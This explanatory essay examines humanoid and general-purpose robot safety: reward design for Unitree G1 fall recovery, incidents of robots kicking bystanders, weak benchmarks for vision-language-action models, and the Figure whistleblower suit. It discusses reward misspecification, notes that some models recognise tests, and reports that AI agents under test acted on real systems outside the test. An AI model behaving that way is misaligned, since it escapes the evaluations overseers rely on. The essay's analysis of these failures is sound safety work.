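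## The Unitree G1 and movement learned by trial and error

Training can produce a walking robot's movements, whereas in a driverless car it mostly produces the software that recognises objects and predicts where they will go. A well-known example is the G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. It is shaped roughly like a person and has to balance actively to stay upright. It has 29 motorised joints, weighs over 30 kilograms, and often performs kung fu in front of crowds.

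A robot like this will sometimes fall, and it can land in so many positions that engineers struggle to write rules for getting up from all of them. Many now use reinforcement learning instead. A policy tries out movements, a formula called the reward gives each one a score, and a training program adjusts the policy to make high-scoring movements more likely.

### Practice in a simulator

Beginners fall constantly, and a real robot would soon break, so the practice takes place in a simulator. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ROOF*, trained a G1 to get up from underneath furniture and other obstacles by running 4,096 simulations at once. One simulated hour in all of them adds up to about 170 days of practice. Each attempt works like this:

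1. The simulator puts the robot's body in a starting position, often lying on the floor.
2. Fifty times a second, the policy receives 93 numbers. They describe the robot's tilt and rotation, the angle and speed of each joint, and the policy's own last command.
3. The policy sets a target angle for each of the 29 joints.
4. The simulator works out how the body moves, and the reward formula scores the result.

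No simulator is exact, so a policy trained on one simulated floor with one set of motors may depend on details that differ in the real machine. Engineers therefore vary the simulation at random. Lu and colleagues varied the friction, the mass of the robot's parts, the strength of its motors and the delay before it responded to a command, and they gave it unexpected pushes. A policy that works in all these versions is more likely to work on the real robot. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) adds a check in a second simulator before the policy runs on a real Unitree H1-2, a different humanoid from the G1.

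Even so, robots usually perform worse in reality than in simulation. Lu and colleagues' simulated robot stood up in 88.5% of trials under plates it could lift but not move any other way, and in 98.6% under loose plates. The real G1 succeeded in 95 of 150 attempts, or 63%. It faced different obstacles, so the simulator's errors explain only part of the gap.

A change of ground alone can make a policy fail, even in a simulator. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) tested an earlier method that got a G1 up in 99% of trials on a flat floor. It succeeded in only 23% of trials on uneven ground and 10% on wavy ground. The paper's own method reached 93% on uneven ground but only 56% on wavy ground.

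These percentages count whether the robot ends up standing, and they leave out whatever its limbs hit on the way.

### A reward for getting up

A simple reward for each fiftieth of a second might be:

*r* = *h*/*H* + *u* − 0.1*e*

Here *h* is the height of the robot's head and *H* is that height when the robot stands. The term *u* runs from 0 when the robot is lying down to 1 when it is upright, and *e* measures how hard the motors work, from 0 to 1. The policy's total score is the sum over the whole attempt.

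Suppose an attempt lasts ten seconds and somebody is kneeling beside the fallen robot. Lying still, the robot has its head at a fifth of standing height and uses no effort. Standing takes an effort of 0.2, a gentle rise 0.4 and a violent one 1. Three ways of getting up then score as follows:

| Movement | Waiting | Rising | Standing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise violently in 1 second | 0 | 50 | 891 | 941 |
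| Rise gently in 5 seconds | 0 | 265 | 495 | 760 |
| Wait 4 seconds for the person to leave, then rise violently | 40 | 50 | 495 | 585 |

Training pushes the policy towards the first row, because waiting loses 356 points. The formula contains only the robot's height, tilt and effort, so it has no penalty for kicking the person. Hitting the person might slow a leg and lose a point or two, but hitting a cushion would have the same effect.

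Published rewards have more terms, but the added ones mostly concern the robot itself. *FRASA* (2024) rewards closeness to an upright posture, with small penalties for jerky commands and for the robot hitting itself. *Learning to Recover* (2025), which covers robots with wheels on their legs, penalises collisions that could damage the robot's structure.

Adding the word "person" to the formula would not be enough either, because the simulator would also need people for the policy to practise around, and the real robot would need a way to detect them. Lu and colleagues' policy receives no camera images. The robot gets up by feel and pushes movable things out of its way, so it would treat someone leaning over it as another obstacle.

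This also limits how much simulated practice can add to a safety record. A billion simulated recoveries with nobody nearby give almost no evidence of how often a real recovery would hurt a bystander.

### High scores for unwanted movements

Reward misspecification occurs when a formula gives high scores to behaviour its designers do not want. He, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe a clear case in *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*. They first trained a simulated G1 to stand up, with only weak penalties on how it moved. The reward covered height, uprightness, standing on both feet and a few similar aims. The policy learned to stand up in less than a second, using a motion the researchers call fast but unsafe and impossible to use on the real robot.

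The researchers kept the sequence of positions but slowed it to eight seconds. They then trained a second policy to follow the slow version, with strong penalties on abrupt movement and with varied ground and starting positions. With this policy, a real G1 got up on six kinds of terrain. The researchers wanted slow movements because the hardware could perform them, but slowing a limb would also make a blow from it much milder. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a limb moving eight times slower has 1/64 of the energy.

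Lu and colleagues anticipated a similar problem. Their reward gives points for reducing the overlap between the robot and the obstacle above it. If every reduction counted, a policy could collect points forever by sliding the robot out and back in. The formula therefore gives points only when the robot beats its best result so far in that attempt. They could not leave these points out, because without this kind of guidance the success rate under the lift-only plates fell from 88.5% to 18.9%. Designers often need extra terms to get any useful behaviour, and each added term creates another opportunity for error.

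In both examples the engineers dealt with the problem before putting the policy on a robot, as careful engineers should. But a kick that hits someone only when they are kneeling in the wrong place is much harder to notice in a simulator than an obviously unusable one-second leap.

### The injury in February 2026

Landymore's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* describes footage that circulated in February 2026. A G1 lost its balance while performing for a crowd in China. A man who appeared to be its operator tried to catch it. The robot hit the ground, thrashed its limbs and struck him in the nose, which bled heavily.

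Eren Chen, who shared the video, blamed the training. He wrote that Unitree's robot "is trained to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". Chen says he works for Booster Robotics, a rival maker, so he has an interest in the matter and probably some expertise. Futurism, which published Landymore's article, thinks he may be right, because G1s in other videos often, but not always, thrash after falling. The article includes no reply from Unitree, and the company does not seem to have explained the accident publicly.

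Chen's account fits the arithmetic of rewards well, but the G1's getting-up controller may not have been trained with rewards. A 2025 paper by He and colleagues describes the controller supplied with the robot as hand-crafted. It replayed a fixed movement that worked only when the robot lay face up on a flat surface. Unitree may have replaced it with a trained policy in the following year, or the performers may have installed their own software. The thrashing could also have come from a kung fu routine that continued after the robot fell. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* mentions a robot at a school sports day in Xinjiang that tripped and then began kicking towards the other performers.

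Nobody can tell from a video which of these happened. An investigator would need the robot's software and its record of commands, which the NTSB had for Uber's car. Either way, a G1 on the ground can hit someone who reaches for it, and a movement replayed from a file adjusts to that person no more than a trained one does.

### Kicks that were part of the show

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang, kicked a boy in the stomach. His mother said he was not seriously hurt. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* says the robot was probably a G1 and that nobody has established the exact cause. Someone was reportedly operating it remotely, and the database lists remote-operation systems among those allegedly involved. *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, a Polish report (Kowal, 2026), instead describes a pre-programmed routine. Both accounts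 could be true, since an operator can start a stored routine with a remote control.

The kick was apparently part of the act. 星岛头条's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, describes the robot moving steadily forward as it punched and kicked, with children and parents gathered around it. The main problem was therefore how close the crowd stood, as it would be with an unfenced factory arm.

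A worse injury had happened the previous November at a science museum in Xiangyang. City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* reports that a staff member was controlling the robot by remote when it stepped forward and kicked a girl in the face. The museum said the operator had misjudged the distance. 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a Chinese magazine report, confirms that Unitree made the robot and adds that the site had no barrier.

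In December 2025, a G1 was copying the movements of a man in a motion-capture suit. When he kicked, the robot copied the kick and hit him in the groin (Lam (2025), *Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator*). As far as the video shows, the robot followed him accurately.

Barriers help, but a robot also has to be able to stop. At a shopping centre in Linyi in March 2026, staff had put up a safety line and told people to keep back. A boy climbed over the line, and a robot performing a martial arts sequence hit him with its leg. *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (胡, 2026) quotes the rental company as saying that the robot could not promptly break off a routine once it had received the command. If that is accurate, the robot lacked the ability to stop promptly, which every fenced factory arm has.

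More crowds will stand near these machines. Makers shipped almost 25,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to figures in 观察者网's *刚发布一天，宇树机器人空翻表演甩断腿* (2026). Many went to laboratories and schools, but performance was also a major use.

### Penalties, limits and going limp

The most direct fix is to penalize the robot for hitting a person, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. In the example above, waiting loses 356 points, so with a penalty of 300, kicking would still score higher even if it were certain to hit someone. If the chance of a hit is 10%, the penalty has to exceed 3,560 before waiting scores higher. But if imperfect sensors leave a 1% chance of hitting someone on every attempt to rise, a penalty above about 84,000 makes staying on the floor permanently the best-scoring policy.

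A safety controller could instead cap the force or speed of each joint. That would weaken the robot's performance, since it needs strong legs to lift itself and quick ones to catch its balance. Capping motor force alone does little to slow a leg that is already swinging. Zhou Di, an engineer whom 胡 interviewed, says that at many shows nobody reduces the robots' force or range of movement, because the organisers want an impressive performance.

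Lu and colleagues penalise contact with an obstacle only when the force exceeds 300 newtons, roughly the weight of a 30-kilogram object. That threshold may be reasonable for a table, but the same force would be a hard shove against a person's face.

Going limp is the simplest remedy, but a limp robot cannot control how it lands. *SafeFall* (2025) compared three responses in simulation: a trained protective fall, a limp mode in which the motors only resist movement, and a walking policy that kept running. The protective fall reduced peak contact force by 68% compared with the walking policy, and also reduced forces compared with the limp mode. The study measured damage to the robot, so it does not show which response is safest for a person underneath.

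Cutting the power is much easier to justify once the robot is on the floor. A standing humanoid falls over when its motors stop, but one lying down can't fall any further and is about as harmless as a stopped factory arm. An engineer could write a rule that switches off the motors whenever the body has been close to horizontal for half a second, and keeps them off until someone presses a button.

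The rule means that someone has to come and help a fallen robot. He et al. note that robots fell in 26 of 46 trials at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots, and needed human help after 25 of the falls. That would be a serious drawback in a collapsed building, but hardly one at a show with an operator standing by. The rule would also interrupt any routine that includes rolling on the ground, and lengthening the delay to allow for this would give the limbs more time to thrash.

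A manual switch is a weaker substitute. The manual for a humanoid from UBTECH, another Chinese maker, tells operators to stiffen an uncontrolled robot's joints by remote control and, if that fails, to press a power switch on its back. To reach that switch, the operator has to get close to the moving arms and legs. 观察者网 reports that Unitree's launch video for the H2-X, a newer humanoid it showed in October 2026, advises people to stay at least two to three metres away.

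## Robots that follow instructions in words

The policy that gets a G1 off the floor does nothing else. A robot that helps around a house would need thousands of skills, and designing a reward for each would take far too long. Many developers now use a vision-language-action model, which is trained to take camera images and an instruction in words, such as "put the mug in the sink", and output robot movements. People can ask such a robot to do things its makers never tried, which makes it useful but very hard to test.

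### From pictures and text to movement

Google introduced the term in 2023 with a model called RT-2. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, survey the work since then. Developers usually build a model like this:

1. They start with a vision-language model, a large neural network already trained on images and text from the internet. It can answer questions about a photograph but has never moved anything.
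2. People operate robots by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the positions of the joints and the operators' commands. Physical Intelligence, an American company, trained its π0 model on about 10,000 hours of such demonstrations.
3. A training program adjusts the model until it responds to the images and the instruction with movements close to the ones the operators made.
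4. The developers often train the model further on recordings of one particular robot or task, which they call fine-tuning.

RT-2 expressed movements as pieces of text, so it could output them in the same way as words. Many newer models start from random numbers and refine them into a short sequence of movements. Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, give the formula for a closely related model at the Toyota Research Institute:

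*A*ᵏ⁻¹ = *α*(*A*ᵏ − *γ* *ε*(*O*, *A*ᵏ, *k*))

*A*ᵏ is the sequence of movements with *k* rounds of refinement left. The input *O* consists of the camera images, the robot's position and the instruction. The network's output *ε* estimates how much random noise remains in the sequence, and *α* and *γ* control how much of it each round removes. Because the process starts from random numbers, the robot may move differently each time it is in the same scene, so testers have to repeat each test.

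Toyota's model plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time, and the robot carries out the first 0.8 seconds before the model plans again. Somebody walking at 1.6 metres per second covers almost 1.3 metres in those 0.8 seconds. The model cannot react to that person until it plans again, so something else has to react in the meantime. In Toyota's robots, the movements pass through a conventional controller that also handles collision avoidance.

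Most of these models also have no memory. Kadam and Parsa explain that the models usually receive only the current images, partly because processing long image histories takes a lot of computing. If a toddler crawls behind a kitchen counter, nothing in the next image shows that the child is there. Uber's software lost its record of Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it relabelled her, and most vision-language-action models never keep such a record.

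The leading systems include Physical Intelligence's π0.7, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. Gemini Robotics 1.5 alternates between reasoning in words and moving, and it has transferred skills between different robots, including a humanoid. Nvidia trained GR00T N1.7 partly on 20,000 hours of first-person video from people. Figure, an American maker of humanoids, has its own model, Helix.

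According to Kadam and Parsa, the field took less than four years to go from RT-2 to robots that clean unfamiliar homes. Waymo worked for eleven years before opening its taxi service to the public.

### Ten to sixty trials

Testing one of these robots is slow because somebody has to arrange the objects, give the instruction, watch, record success or failure and put everything back for each trial. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) puts the usual number of trials at 10 to 60 and notes that researchers often do not report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) criticizes many papers for giving a success rate with little or no information about the number of attempts or what counted as success.

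If a robot succeeds in a share *p* of *n* independent trials, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

±1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a robot that succeeds half the time, the margin of error in the measured success rate is 31 percentage points either way after 10 trials, 14 after 50 and 10 after 100. Halving the margin takes four times as many trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that it takes about 356 trials of each robot to distinguish one that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time.

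These calculations concern success rates. Danger is harder to measure because it should be much rarer. If a robot completes 30 trials without endangering anyone, the 3/*n* rule shows only that fewer than about one attempt in ten is dangerous.

### Toyota's blind trials

Barreiros and colleagues tested their models far more carefully than is usual. They trained the models on almost 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including recordings of more than 500 tasks at Toyota, then ran 1,800 trials on real robots and over 47,000 in simulation. The real tasks ranged from putting a kiwi in the centre of a table to coring and slicing an apple, which required the robot to take a knife out of its sheath.

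The researchers tested each policy 50 times on each real task in each set of conditions. For every starting arrangement of objects, they ran all the competing policies in random order, and the person scoring the attempts did not know which policy was controlling the robot. That person used a picture of the intended arrangement, laid over the live camera image, to put the objects back in the same places. Other staff later rechecked about 27% of the scores and disagreed about success in 2.3% of those cases.

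Models that had learned many tasks before fine-tuning did better overall than models trained on a single task, and they needed three to five times less data to learn a new task. Their advantage grew when the researchers introduced unfamiliar objects, clutter or a different robot station, but performance still dropped on most tasks under these conditions.

On the project's website, Barreiros and colleagues report that even with 50 trials, the uncertainty range was 20 to 30 percentage points wide. They warn of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

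The study also shows that careful testing can measure a model's performance accurately without revealing that the model is faulty. After the trials, the researchers found an error in their training code that had scaled some of the data incorrectly. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so they ran a smaller check in simulation. Correcting the error made little difference in familiar conditions but improved performance in unfamiliar ones.

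Another repair had a side effect. Some demonstrations began with the robot standing still because the operator was slow to start, and policies trained on them sometimes had trouble starting to move. When the researchers removed the motionless moments, the single-task policies improved in simulation, but the general model more often carried out tasks that nobody had asked for. This is only odd in a simulation, but a real robot holding a knife could hurt someone that way.

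If none of the 1,800 real trials was dangerous and all of them tested the same policy, the 3/*n* rule would put the rate of dangerous attempts below about one in 600. At a rate of one in 600, a household robot doing 20 tasks a day would do something dangerous about once a month.

### Moving the salad dressing

Researchers save time by testing in simulation, most often on LIBERO, a set of tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. Many models succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects are moved by amounts too small to see.

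The researchers therefore made larger changes to the scenes. In one task, the robot had to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and grasped at air. It also made almost the same movements when the instruction was "xxx".

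When Zhou and colleagues moved objects to new positions, the models' success rates often fell from over 90% to zero. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 did better than the other two models, but succeeded in only 38% of attempts in one group of tasks.

Most of these failures, such as grasping at air, would only annoy an owner. But if a person's hand were where the bottle used to be, a robot that repeats a memorised movement without checking what is in front of it might close its gripper on the hand. An unfenced factory arm would carry on with its program in much the same way.

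Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models and model variants with seven kinds of change. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for four of them:

| Model | Original scene | Camera moved | Arm starts in another position | Objects moved or added | Instruction reworded | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
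| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 | 67.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 71.8 | 80.0 |

OpenVLA-OFT seems to cope well with reworded instructions, but Fei and colleagues found that in one group of tasks it did about as well with no instruction at all. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, it almost always failed, and the robot still tended to reach for the soup. The model had apparently learned which movement went with which scene and made little use of the words, so rewording them had little effect.

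Some of the disturbances that Fei and colleagues call modest were large. They moved the camera by up to 75 degrees around the scene, or to twice its original distance. Each model had also been fine-tuned on LIBERO's few scenes, which encourages memorisation. The results are therefore better evidence about narrow training followed by an easy test than about how a commercial robot would behave. They do show that a model can have a 97% success rate while relying on this kind of memorisation.

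Testing each kind of change separately may not show how well a robot will cope with several at once. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on single changes and on pairs, with 2,000 trials for each condition. It coped with pairs less often than they would have expected from its results on the individual changes. Seven kinds of change can occur, alone or together, in 127 combinations, and a move from a laboratory to somebody's home could involve all seven at once.

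### Newer models and real robots

Scores on the harder tests have risen quickly. Fei and colleagues measured a 53.6% success rate for π0 on LIBERO-Plus tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 85.7% for π0.5 and 87.8% for a new model, which was fine-tuned only on LIBERO's original demonstrations, without practice on the changes in the test. Its developers say that moved cameras and large rearrangements of objects remain a problem.

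A high score on one benchmark is also weak evidence of how a model will do on another. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 96.9% of LIBERO tasks but only 41.4% of the tasks in RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens. On the RoboCasa tasks that involved picking things up and putting them down, it succeeded 21.5% of the time.

General-purpose AI models have begun to compete with specialised robot models. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 57.1% of attempts in RoboLab, a simulated robot test, compared with 42.9% for the best robot model listed. A robot maker could switch to such a model without spending years on development, but its test results for the old model would not apply to the new one.

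Researchers have also made tests on real robots larger and easier to compare. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) tests seven policies, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, on 12 tabletop tasks, with 50 training demonstrations for each task. The researchers aimed for 30 trials of each policy on each task. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) shares the recordings of the trials. Recordings of successful attempts stop when the task is complete, so they do not show what the arm did next.

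*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines 42 simulated tasks with 18 real ones on three types of robot. It standardises the lighting, the layout and the way staff reset each scene, and lets other researchers test policies remotely. Another project, RoboArena, has run thousands of trials at seven institutions, but the review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) notes that RoboArena reports neither margins of error nor the number of trials for each policy.

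These projects mostly measure whether robots can do their tasks in new conditions. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that benchmarks for general robot policies focus on this rather than on repeatability, speed or safety. A robot that stands still and one that knocks a pan of hot oil off the stove lower the success rate by the same amount. A robot can also complete a task dangerously, for example by carrying a knife past someone's face on the way to the drawer.

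### Judging whether an instruction could hurt someone

A robot that follows instructions accurately may still hurt people if an instruction is harmful. Somebody may give a harmful instruction by mistake, or without knowing that a child is in the next room. Researchers have therefore tested whether the language models that might direct robots can recognise harmful instructions.

Hundt, Azeem and colleagues gave language models descriptions of people and of tasks for a robot in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024). The tasks included deciding whom to rescue first and taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane. A model failed the safety part of the test if it accepted a harmful task or called it feasible. According to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*,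 every model failed critical safety checks and approved at least one command that could cause serious harm.

Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, reports that the researchers concluded that robots powered by popular AI models are unsafe for general use. That conclusion goes further than the test can support today. The models included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are several generations old, and the researchers judged written answers, so no robot carried out an instruction such as taking someone's wheelchair. A single approval of a harmful instruction also shows that a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

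Their recommendation of independent safety certification depends less on the age of the models. Azeem told PsyPost, in *LLM-powered robots are prone to discriminatory and dangerous behavior*, that robots working with vulnerable people need standards "at least as high as those for a new medical device". The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients fatal overdoses, was once a new medical device, so the value of certification depends heavily on what the certifier checks.

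Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), tests similar judgements. A model receives an instruction and a description of a situation, sometimes with an image, and decides whether carrying out the instruction would be desirable. For example, it might receive an image of a lit stove and an instruction to put a plastic bowl on it. The researchers then compare the model's answers with people's.

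The score measures agreement with people, so a model loses points both for approving something dangerous and for rejecting something harmless. In a home, a robot that refuses to put away a clean spoon is a nuisance, but one that agrees to put the bowl on the stove may start a fire.

The researchers also tested the effect of giving the model a constitution, a list of written rules to apply to each instruction. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which begin by forbidding a robot to injure a human being, are a short example. Anyone can read a constitution and object to a rule, but people still have to test how the model applies it in a particular kitchen.

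A rule given in words protects people only if the words affect how the robot moves. If a robot fetches soup whatever the instruction says, adding "and don't hurt anyone" is unlikely to help. A developer could have a separate model check each instruction before the robot starts. This would stop some harmful requests, but it would not catch accidents during harmless tasks, such as handing someone a cup.

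A model's answers in a written test may also be a poor guide to what a robot using that model will do in a home. Some models can recognise when someone is testing them, and in 2026, AI agents under test acted on real computer systems outside the test.

### More data

Developers can reasonably reply that these are faults of early models and that broader training reduces them. Fei and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. They trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes, and its success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the arm started in a different position.

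Fei and colleagues used the same system to generate the training scenes and the test, so the training covered the same kinds of change as the test. This is a sensible way to fix a known weakness, but it gives less reason to expect improvement on kinds of change that nobody has thought of.

Larger collections of real demonstrations help too. Kadam and Parsa report steady gains for one model, LingBot-VLA, as its developers increased the training data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. Physical Intelligence found that data from other robots and places was important for π0.5's performance in unfamiliar homes. Web data mainly helped with unfamiliar objects and had no statistically significant effect on overall success. Lin, Arora and colleagues, most of them at Toyota, still say that gaps in the available robot data limit how well these models generalise.

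Robots can also learn from their own mistakes. Physical Intelligence combined demonstrations with the robot's attempts and corrections by human experts, then used reinforcement learning to improve the policy. One round of this training roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso. A robot that fails one attempt in ten would need about 17 halvings to fail only once in a million attempts. Not every failure is dangerous, so fewer halvings might be enough to make dangerous failures that rare.

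Less evidence supports safety training. The experiments with more data measured whether the robot completed its task, and a robot can get much better at a task such as slicing apples without getting any better at noticing a person's fingers.

### Too many tasks to test

An engineer can watch a factory arm's one program run from beginning to end, but a robot that takes instructions has no fixed list of movements to check. *X2Real* (2026) argues that testers cannot judge a general policy only by its average success on a few fixed tasks, because its makers also claim that it can handle other objects, rooms and instructions.

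Suppose a kitchen robot can perform 20 actions on 100 objects in 50 places, which makes 100,000 possible instructions. Testing each instruction 30 times, at two minutes per trial, would take one robot more than eleven years of continuous work. A hundred robots could finish in six weeks, which a large company could afford. But the trials would cover only one kitchen, with no one else in it.

Testers do not need to treat every instruction separately, because results for similar tasks can support each other. A robot that can put a cup on a shelf, for example, can probably put a mug there. But it is hard to know which tasks are similar for the model. A person would expect a robot that can put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on to be able to do one after the other. Zhou and colleagues found a model that could do each task separately but consistently failed when a single instruction asked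 for both.

Engineers could add a safety controller, like those used in factories, that limits the robot's speed and force near people. It would prevent many crushed fingers and bruises, whatever the instruction was. But it would not prevent the robot from handing a child a bottle of bleach, because the robot can do that slowly and gently.

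## Figure and 1X and the pace of home humanoid development

Figure and 1X are developing humanoids to do housework. Both companies have recently gone from prototype to product in public, so they are a good test of the premise that development is slow.

### From prototype to sale

Brett Adcock founded Figure in 2022, the year given in Sacra's *Figure AI*, a company profile. The company showed its first humanoid, Figure 01, in 2023, followed by Figure 02 in August 2024 and Figure 03 in October 2025. Futurism reports that Figure 02 robots spent 11 months on an assembly line at a BMW plant in the United States. Figure has forecast that it will have more than 200,000 robots in factories and homes by 2029, according to Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*

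1X, the older company, started in Norway in 2014 and spent years on a robot with wheels. It showed a prototype of NEO, its walking robot for the home, in August 2024 and began taking orders on 28 October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. In its announcement of a new factory in Hayward, California, 1X (2026) says it sold its whole first year's output, more than 10,000 robots, in five days. But reserving one took only a refundable $200 deposit, as SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* points out, so some of those buyers may never pay the rest.

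1X's factory began full production on 30 April 2026. It can build 10,000 robots a year, and the company plans to raise that to more than 100,000 by the end of 2027.

It is unclear whether any customer has received a NEO. In April, 1X was sending the robots it built to its own laboratory and to what it called internal home testing, and planned to ship the first ones to customers later in the year. In July, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected NEO to reach American homes at the end of 2026. On 9 October, *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) still described it as available for pre-order. 1X does not seem to have published delivery figures.

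1X took 14 months to go from showing a prototype to taking orders, and will have taken about 28 months to reach customers if the first robots arrive in December. That is fast for a machine meant to work around children without a safety fence.

A defender of the argument could reply that we should measure development from the first humanoids, not from the founding of today's companies. Waseda University in Tokyo built a humanoid in the early 1970s, Honda unveiled ASIMO in 2000, and Boston Dynamics introduced Atlas in 2013, as Brooks recounts in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. New companies inherit what those researchers learned about motors and balance. This is a reasonable reply, but few of the earlier machines worked in a family home. Half a century of research has therefore left almost no record of household accidents, and Pinker's culture of safety depends on studying such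 records.

### Finding a fault with 100,000 robots in use

Development speed matters partly because it affects how many robots are in use when a fault first appears. Suppose NEO had a fault that injured someone once every 100,000 days of use, and 1X needed eight weeks after the first injury to repair every robot, which is how long Waymo took after detecting its first school-bus violation.

| Robots in use | Average wait for the first injury | Average further injuries before the repair |
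|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 days | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 10 days | 6 |
| 100,000 | 1 day | 56 |

A hundred test robots would have about a 70% chance of running for a year without revealing the fault. If 1X then sold robots slowly, it would probably find the fault while few people owned one. With 100,000 robots in use, more than 50 people would be hurt while 1X's engineers fixed the fault, even if the engineers worked as fast as Waymo's.

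1X could limit this risk by waiting until several thousand NEOs had spent a year in homes before it expanded production. But it plans to increase capacity tenfold within 20 months of opening the factory, which leaves little time for that. Vikram Kothari, who runs the factory, promises "rapid iteration, and zero compromise on quality". Rapid iteration helps with repairs, but it also gives each version of the robot less time to build up a record.

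### Gruendel's lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, says the company sacrificed safety for speed, and sued it on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns, and had dismissed several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

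Figure denies these allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court.

Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint. Gruendel says that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the robots' risks. Adcock and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved a safety plan but allegedly told him they disliked written product requirements. If true, that would be a serious problem, because verification means checking a machine against its requirements.

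At the start of 2025, according to the complaint, Adcock asked what it would take to put Figure's robots in homes. Gruendel worried about the robot's strength and the unpredictability of the AI controlling it. He wrote another plan and held a meeting about it, which Adcock did not attend. Gruendel says Adcock also ignored a shorter version.

In July 2025 Gruendel measured how hard Figure 02 could hit. He says it moved at "super-human speed" and struck with 20 times the force at which people begin to feel pain. He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

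Those numbers describe what the robot could do, which may be very different from what it does while folding towels. In the spring model that designers use for factory robots, the peak force of a collision is proportional to its speed. A limb that hits with 20 times the pain threshold at full speed would only reach the threshold at a twentieth of that speed, and a robot doing gentle housework might well move that slowly. The danger depends on whether a reliable safeguard keeps it from moving faster when a person is close.

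Gruendel says that a robot at Figure malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee standing next to it and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 millimetres) deep in the stainless-steel door. He also says that Figure had no system for recording such near misses. He pressed for an emergency stop to protect employees, and the company allegedly cooperated at first, then mostly abandoned the work. It also allegedly removed another safety feature because somebody disliked how it looked.

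The complaint links some of this to money. Figure showed prospective investors a safety plan that Gruendel had written. Futurism reports his claim that the plan contributed to their decision to invest and that Edelberg "gutted" it afterwards. Gruendel says he warned that weakening the plan could look fraudulent. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that investors valued Figure at $39 billion in September 2025, the month Gruendel lost his job, which was 15 times its value in early 2024.

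Both sides have a lot at stake, since Gruendel is asking for damages and Figure has investors to reassure. A court could check some of the claims fairly easily. Figure should have records of the impact tests and both versions of the safety plan, and an inspection would show whether the refrigerator door has a gash in it. Figure's reason for dismissing him would be harder to establish. He says the company gave him a raise of $10,000 a year the day after the impact tests. If so, the explanation of poor performance looks weaker, though it could still be true.

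The press covered the filing widely, but no ruling or settlement seems to have become public since November 2025. A verdict might not establish much about the robots, because the suit is about why an employee lost his job, and Figure could win even if every measurement was correct.

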